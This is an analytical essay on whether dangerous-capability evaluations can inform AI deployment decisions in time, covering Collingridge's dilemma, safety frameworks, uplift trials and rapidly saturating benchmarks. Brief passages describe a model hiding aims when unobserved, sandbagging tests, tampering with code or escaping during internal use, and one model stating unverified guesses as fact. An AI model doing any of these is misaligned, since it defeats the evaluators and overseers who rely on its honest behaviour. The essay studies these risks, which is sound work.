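# Whether evaluation and interpretability science can close the AI risk information gap in time

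## What is the information gap about AI risk, and what would closing it in time mean?

The information gap about AI risk is the difference between what decision makers know about the dangers of an AI model and what they would need to know to decide well about it. The decision makers are chiefly the companies that build the models, which choose whether to train a larger one, whether to let their own staff use it and whether to offer it to the public. Governments are decision makers too, since they write rules and some run testing bodies. The models are general-purpose, so a single model, trained on a very large body of text and other data, can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer.

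Developers don't program these abilities in one by one, so they have to examine a model after training to find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than a hundred experts, finds that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and that researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output. Meanwhile, decisions about these models have to be made by particular dates. Whether research can supply the missing knowledge by then is a new question for AI, though it has come up with earlier technologies.

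### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the old question its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology. Both conditions are seldom met at once. Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen what they would do to the air. Today the effects are plain, but the car is very hard to change. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, and by the time people see the need, change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*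 (2025) applies his line to AI.

Changing a technology already in wide use is difficult partly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe it as technologies coming to depend on one another, so that nobody can change one without changing the others connected to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a widely used technology also has groups with an interest in keeping it.

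One might try to escape Collingridge's dilemma by seeing the harm earlier, or by keeping the technology changeable for longer. Collingridge had no faith in foresight. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his thinking, including his advice to keep options open, manage entrenchment and curb the dogmatism of experts.

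Croy replies to Collingridge that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of what might go wrong and how badly. Nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend on monitoring car exhaust. So even a decision maker who distrusts forecasts and only wants to keep options open needs some advance knowledge of the harm. Croy thinks ignorance comes in degrees, and that most technologies fall somewhere between those whose harms can't be predicted and those whose harms are understood too late.

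History seems to support this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the strongest version of the dilemma, that control is impossible, as plainly false. Industrial democracies learned to limit pollution from new machines because the pollutants were already familiar. They also kept nuclear power and civil aviation fairly safe, although engineers could not fully calculate the risks. Layers of redundant protection helped, as did having a small number of plants or a few standard designs in the hands of competent organisations. Control has been harder where the harm comes about in a new way, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, and where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities.

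General-purpose AI has features of both groups. Security specialists already know how a model that helps a criminal break into a computer does harm, but there is no such track record for a model that pursues aims its developer never intended. "Diffuse and weakly defined" is also a fair description of a product with so many uses. However, building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so people still have to make the decision well in only a few places.

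### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

The car took decades to become entrenched, and AI is moving much faster. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

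Out of this comes what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers have to make choices about general-purpose AI before there is strong evidence about its benefits and risks. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. This is close to Collingridge but not quite the same. His early decision maker has too little knowledge to justify acting. The early policymaker in the evidence dilemma can act, and may then be stuck with a bad rule, because rules become entrenched too. (How much evidence a government should demand before it acts has been in dispute since at least 2023.)

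Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two kinds of missing information. The first is information nobody has, such as whether a given model will behave in an office as it did in the laboratory. The second is information only the developer has, such as what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on the company's private tests. Better science helps with the first kind, but a government needs disclosure or access to get the second. Any estimate of how fast the information gap might close has to allow for both.

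Bengio and colleagues use the narrower term "evaluation gap" for the fact that a model's performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. A model can do very well on an exam and still disappoint the firm that buys it, or do badly on a test of a dangerous skill that it actually has. The evaluation gap is therefore one cause of the information gap, and the evidence dilemma is the predicament that the information gap creates for policymakers.

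Governments that regulate AI quite differently are beginning to agree that this gap exists, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site. In 2023 Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test AI models, and by the post's count eleven jurisdictions, including the European Union, India and Singapore, have followed a similar approach.

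### The methods, and the rules that depend on them

Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They matter most here because past experience is least useful for understanding them. Three kinds of research aim to provide evidence about their risks.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers may give the model exam questions or a practice network to break into, or compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. They observe behaviour under test and then have to infer from it what would happen elsewhere.

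A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and interpretability researchers try to explain what the model does from the computations it performs with those numbers. One hope is that this might reveal something the model would not show in a test, such as an aim it pursues only when it thinks it is unobserved.

Measurement science is the study of tests. Its practitioners ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, how large its error is, and whether a second laboratory would get the same result. Older fields have institutions that check this, and buyers of steel or insulin seldom have to think about them.

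Results from these methods inform decisions mainly through safety frameworks, which are policies that developers publish to tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises to act. Bengio and colleagues call such promises if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

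Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. The frameworks differ widely in what their thresholds trigger. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would release a model at its "moderate" risk level with suitable mitigations, but not at "high", and would stop development at "critical". OpenAI's "high" level called for safeguards and security controls, and its "critical" level called for halting further development until stronger ones were in place. Unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Thresholds are usually described in words, so somebody has to judge from test results whether a model meets them.

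### When a result is decision-relevant

An accurate test result can still be useless to the person who has to decide. A result is decision-relevant if it arrives before the decision, separates cases that call for different decisions, and the decision maker trusts it enough to act on it. A finding that comes a week after a model's release is too late for the release decision, though it may help with the next model and might even justify withdrawing this one. If safe and dangerous models get similar scores, the scores don't help tell them apart, however early they arrive. And a regulator who suspects that the testers did not try very hard will not act on a result, even if it is prompt and separates safe models from dangerous ones.

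A result can meet the conditions of timing and separation but fail on trust, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Under its safety framework, it will hold back any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer's own testers build forty practice networks, designed so that a model past this threshold should get into at least ten. The new model gets into one. The result comes early enough to affect the release decision, and it meets the separation condition because the developer would release the model after one success but not after fifteen.

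A regulator who can still object to the release sees the score but cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. The developer has not published the practice networks or how much computing time it allowed for each attempt. No outside laboratory has repeated the test, and the testers report to the manager in charge of the launch.

Some rough numbers help. Suppose the regulator began with a 20% chance that the model was past the threshold, and will tolerate at most 5%. Suppose also that in a properly run test a model past the threshold would score this low only one time in twenty, while a model short of the threshold would always score this low. If the regulator is sure that the testers ran the test properly, the chance of a dangerous model falls to

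(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1%,

and the release can go ahead. But suppose the regulator thinks it as likely as not that the testers made too little effort, in which case any model at all would have scored low. Then a dangerous model would produce this score with probability 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525, and the chance that the model is dangerous comes out at

(0.2 × 0.525) / (0.2 × 0.525 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.105 / 0.905, or nearly 12%.

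That is well over the limit. The same score is enough for a decision maker who watched the test to clear the model, but not for one who did not, so whether a result is decision-relevant depends on who is deciding. In this case, an outside laboratory could fix the problem without discovering anything new about the model, by rerunning the test with proper effort and reporting the result. But it would have to do so within three weeks, and here the conditions start to conflict, because earning trust uses up some of that time.

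Closing the information gap in time means knowing enough to make the decision at hand before it has to be made. This does not require full knowledge, and the regulator in the example never needs to learn for certain whether the model is dangerous.

### Before which deployment?

Deployment need not happen on a single day, although developers and governments often speak of testing a model "before deployment". Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting a system into operational use, making it available to users in real-world settings. They define release separately, as making a model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. On the ordinary meaning of these words, a model can be deployed well before its release, since the developer's own programmers are users and their work is a real-world setting. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model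 in its own work, often before any public release. External deployment is use by customers or the public.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to its engineers in February, tests it for dangerous capabilities in March and releases it in May. The tests come two months before the release but a month after the engineers start using the model. The release date is the one that matters for misuse by the public, but the risk that the model itself might do damage, for example by tampering with the developer's code or escaping onto the internet, begins in February. Outsiders are badly placed to judge how serious the risk from internal use is, because they may not know that the model exists. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

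A model can also be in use outside its developer before it is released. The OECD site's post describes how Anthropic, after finding that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, gave several organisations access to the unreleased model so that they could secure their own systems.

The stages differ in what Collingridge called corrigibility, or how easily a developer can reverse a decision. A company can cut off customers' and employees' access to a model that runs on its own computers, but the code the model has already written for them remains. It cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the case for knowing the risks before release is strongest there. Training is also a decision. Where a company's framework provides for halting development, as Meta's and OpenAI's did, a test of the finished model may come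 in time to stop the next training run, but not the run that produced the model.

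## What can dangerous-capability tests tell a decision maker?

Researchers tested language models for bias, toxicity and false statements for some time before they tried to test them for the ability to cause a disaster. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), and the field still uses much of their vocabulary. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

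Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to find out whether it tends to. They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. A capability test therefore only has to establish what the model can do, without predicting what anybody will do with it. Establishing what a model can do has still turned out to be difficult.

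### From threat model to threshold

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, with what resources, and what the AI model would contribute. For the developer in the earlier example, the threat might be a small criminal gang with ordinary computer skills that uses the model to break into a firm's network and then demands a ransom. A foreign intelligence service would require a different test because it already employs people who can do most of the work. Shevlane and colleagues list unknown threat models as a limit of the method, because testers can't test for a route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

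Next the testers list the steps the gang would have to complete. The harm requires all of them, so the gang's chances depend heavily on the hardest ones. Suppose there are four steps, and that without AI the gang would manage them with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 5%, each assuming the earlier steps succeed. Its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.8%. A model that makes the first two steps certain raises this to only 2.5%. A model that helps only with the last step, lifting it from 5% to 25%, raises it to 9%. Anyone who tested only the easy steps would wrongly judge the first model to be more dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, said in a call for proposals open until April 2025 that it preferred tests of the bottlenecks in a threat model to tests of general skills.

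Testers usually can't measure performance on the hard step directly. They can't, for example, let an amateur try to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. Instead they use a proxy, a safe task that seems to need the same skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes written questions, tasks that the model carries out as an agent using software tools, and trials in which people work with the model's help. The trials are slower and more expensive. A proxy has construct validity if higher scores on it go with better performance at the real task. Testers can seldom check this directly because they usually can't run the real task.

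The next step is elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model to show its full ability. They may rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools, allow it more computing time or train it further on similar tasks. They may also test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, for its model Claude Mythos 5, the company ran its expert exercises and some of its automated biology tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards against harmful answers.

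Finally, the testers score the attempts and compare the result with a threshold. Frameworks usually describe their thresholds in words, so somebody has to choose the score that counts as reaching one. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology exercises. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two of the company's earlier models had scored slightly higher. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which left out small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and did not treat it as a sign of lesser ability. That seems reasonable, but it means Anthropic relied on its own judgment as well as the score.

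Developers can't run these tests continuously, and a model may improve between rounds. They therefore try to set the pass mark low enough that a model reaches it while still some way short of the real danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this distance a safety buffer. Developers may measure it in months or in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the training methods.

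### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a practice network, testers know it has that ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. A correctly marked score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues called the capabilities that tests miss a capability overhang. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers found that it performed much better when prompted to work through a problem in steps.

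Barnett and Thiergart (2024) built a general argument on this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. In their most striking case, GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one test. When a second team gave it different tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, so a test can't establish an upper bound on its ability.

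The argument is weaker for misuse than for a model that causes harm by itself, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. If the worry is a criminal, testers don't need to find everything the model can do, but they do need to be better than the criminal at bringing out its abilities. They may well be, since they can use a version without safeguards and train it further for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or somebody steals them, and they may never have it against a state with skilled staff and a large budget. If a model pursues its own aims, testers would have to be better than the model itself at bringing out its abilities, and it might use some that no human tester discovered. It might also recognise the test and perform badly on purpose.

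Developers try to forecast whether the next model will be dangerous by testing for precursors, easier abilities that they expect a model to acquire first. If the precursors are missing, they assume that further training is safe for a while. Barnett and Thiergart's second point is that this works only if the precursor appears first, and early enough for testers to notice it before the danger arrives. The gap may be smaller than the testers assumed, or a single improvement in training may produce both abilities at once. A new elicitation technique could do the same without any training. If the danger is misuse, testers still have a chance to catch it in the finished model before release. If the model has harmful aims of its own, that may be too late, since the danger could arise during training or internal use.

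*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts the premise of Barnett and Thiergart's criticism but disputes their conclusion. It recommends that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the size of the margin. The first score on the software flaws was too low by a factor of twenty. A developer who had multiplied it by five as a precaution would have expected 25%, which was still too low by a factor of four.

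Others think certainty is the wrong standard. A November 2024 forum comment on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* separates strict guarantees from probabilistic forecasts. To make a probabilistic forecast, testers estimate a range for the model's ability, and they act if the top of that range, say its 95% upper bound, crosses the threshold. Engineers make decisions this way all the time. But the range has to come from evidence about how much past models improved with better tools, better prompts and extra training, and Open Philanthropy's call listed how to measure and predict such gains among the open questions.

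Barnett and Thiergart seem right that failing to elicit a dangerous capability doesn't prove that a model lacks it. But a decision maker worried about misuse by amateurs doesn't need that proof, and can learn a good deal from a serious attempt by skilled testers. It is far less clear how much they can learn from it about the risk from a capable state or from the model itself.

### Ruling out and ruling in

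Until recently, developers used capability tests mostly to show that a model was too weak to be dangerous. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the model could not perform the dangerous action even with every motive and no obstacles. For example, if a person needs to understand some basic virology to make a weapon, a model that can't answer basic virology questions can't supply that understanding, so a more expensive test is unnecessary. The conclusion holds if the skill is necessary for the harm and the testers made a proper effort to elicit it.

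Luca Righetti's August 2024 post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the tests as having a "weird one-directionality". A model that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous, because many harmless models can also answer basic virology questions.

An easy test can become much less useful to a decision maker as models improve. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and any dangerous model would pass the test. If 10% of harmless models also pass, then a pass raises the chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. If models later improve so much that 90% of harmless ones pass the same test, a pass raises the chance only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%, and the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

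Somebody then has to pay for a harder test. Holden Karnofsky, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), proposed that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could run in principle. For instance, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such a test would be expensive, but success would be hard to explain away. It would also help the designers of cheaper tests, who could look for easier tasks that a model must pass before it could pass the hard one.

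In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". If-then commitments depend on tests that show when a model has crossed a threshold. The foundation wanted tests that could rule a serious risk in as well as out, with tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. It also said that the science of testing was underdeveloped, since researchers didn't understand how post-training improvements would affect results, and that outside testers had too little access to the models. A funder inviting proposals has a reason to emphasize what is missing, but Britain's AI testing institute had also said that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

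Inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, also looked likely to stop working. Buck Shlegeris, who researches evaluations, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that they would "fail over the next year". Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards could contain a capable model, which requires testing the safeguards as well as the model.

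Something similar has happened at Anthropic with automated AI research, another ability its safety framework covers. The company reports that recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated research tests, so these tests can no longer rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 remains below the threshold mainly because staff who relied heavily on the model in their daily work before its release concluded that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. Among 886 recorded uses, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact.

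### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An uplift study costs more than a written test but addresses the decision maker's question more directly. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how well each does at a proxy task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model gave no help. They also want a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. According to their review, existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

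For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

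The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Without being taught how, they had to work out the procedures and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

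The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. In both cases, the expected rate with models was more than double the rate without, and all four rates were far higher than the actual ones.

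The model group did better on some lesser measures. When growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were less useful for choosing specific materials because they often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

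Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely, but the most plausible reading is a modest benefit.

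A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Suppose a regulator initially thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds or made no difference. After learning only that the result was not significant, and assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the regulator should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. For a trebling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%.

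Vaccaro and colleagues warn against concluding from such a result that a model is safe. Because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm in these studies, they want researchers to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, perhaps a fivefold uplift, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Anyone who claims that a model is safe should then show that the effect is within the agreed limit. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, which should reassure a regulator concerned about a fivefold uplift but not one who would act on a doubling.

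The models in the trial did very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but gave novices little help with lab work. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and that a text conversation may be a poor way to teach manual skills. Written tests may therefore exaggerate how much models help untrained people. The trial may also have understated how much the models would help practised users, since 40% of the model group never gave a model a photograph of their work.

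The trial provides little evidence about skilled scientists, or about a determined group with more time and its own software. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model before the eight weeks were over, and the paper appeared six months later, too late to inform decisions about whether to release the models it tested.

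Vaccaro and colleagues propose shortening the wait by predicting a new model's uplift statistically from its scores on cheaper tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming cases. The predictions would require data from many earlier trials. The gap between test scores and laboratory results in Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that early predictions would be rough.

### The judgement on Mythos 5

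Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem in June 2026, when it had to classify Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained. Its framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the scarce, world-leading expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

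Anthropic admitted that it could not be fully confident about the lower threshold, and treated the model as having crossed it. This threshold covers people such as holders of undergraduate science degrees, who are similar to the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. Those participants gained little from earlier models, but that result is compatible with Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's expert reviewers had found that the model could save even specialists substantial time, and the company had no test left that could rule out the danger, so it applied the safeguards by default.

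The higher threshold required a judgement. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using AI models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic read these results as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise on at least some tasks. But the sample was small, and every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the teams would have ranked without it.

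Other evidence suggested less danger. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new. It tended to carry out a flawed plan even after noticing the flaw. In another exercise, five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan turned out to have critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

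Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It relied partly on its experience, mostly in software engineering, that models do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, and assumed that the same holds in biology. That assumption is plausible, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest the same for novices, but a sceptic could reasonably give it less weight because it is an analogy.

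The wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. Neither belief puts the model over the threshold, which is about replacing rare experts, not helping them. A government that cared most about how much faster a hostile state might work could conclude from the same evidence that the danger is already present. Anthropic was worried enough to restrict advanced biology in the version it released to the public.

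Anthropic published its evidence in some detail, and outside experts took part in the exercises. But a company official made the final determination, and there is no formula that another laboratory could use to repeat it. In September 2026 Anthropic also placed the successor model, Mythos 5.1, below the higher threshold, again "with some uncertainty".

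## How long does a dangerous-capability test stay useful as models improve?

Once Anthropic's models beat the best human scores on its automated research tests, the company could no longer use those tests to rule out danger. Testers call this saturation, when the best models score near the top of a test and it can't be used to distinguish between them. Someone then has to build a harder test while models keep improving.

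### Zero Energy and The Last Ones

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. They intended it as their hardest hacking test yet and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through on all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs put a model's true success rate above about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, so they don't prove that it always succeeds.

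The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists defences including encrypted internal traffic, automated protection software and a separate machine for administrators. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. AISI told the models the goal but gave no hints. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

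Most of the differences between this simulated company and a real one make the result less alarming. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and the designers had disabled some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' results.

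A wrongly configured router in the test network let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, so they skipped a stage that the designers had meant them to complete. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test the two starting positions separately, which may keep the test useful for longer.

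According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was easier because it contained a deliberately vulnerable path. The attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

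Step counts on The Last Ones showed models getting closer to finishing before any of them did. The headline results from Zero Energy gave no such warning, because the success rate went from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A test can therefore go from too hard to too easy without ever distinguishing between two models of similar ability.

The result was still useful to network defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also passed on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so similar abilities should be freely available during 2027.

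### METR's time horizons

Whether Zero Energy was unlucky or typical depends on how fast models are improving in general. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours,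 but models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a programmer four minutes. The figure was 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and an estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

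Estimates of how fast time horizons grow depend heavily on which years one counts. METR's older estimate was that horizons double about every seven months, or roughly triple each year. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean a seventeenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that revision, estimates growth at about tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

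METR's task set, like Zero Energy, quickly became less useful. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The 95% confidence interval for the length of task that model could complete, measured by how long a person would take, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR introduced an enlarged set at the end of January, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering the three months to February, already described that set as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not measure reliably above that level.

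The public chart then had no logged updates between 8 May and 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results that drew on much longer tasks. The field's best-known chart therefore could not reliably measure the strongest models for about six months, during which OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

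### Hard benchmarks and frequent releases

Other organisations' hard tests have also saturated within months. Epoch AI, a research group, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. The problems take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated about fourteen months after its launch.

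ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. In September the foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working memory. After six months, the test was either saturated or still able to measure substantial improvement, depending on which software the testers used. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but its results show how quickly models can catch up with a test that experts designed to be hard.

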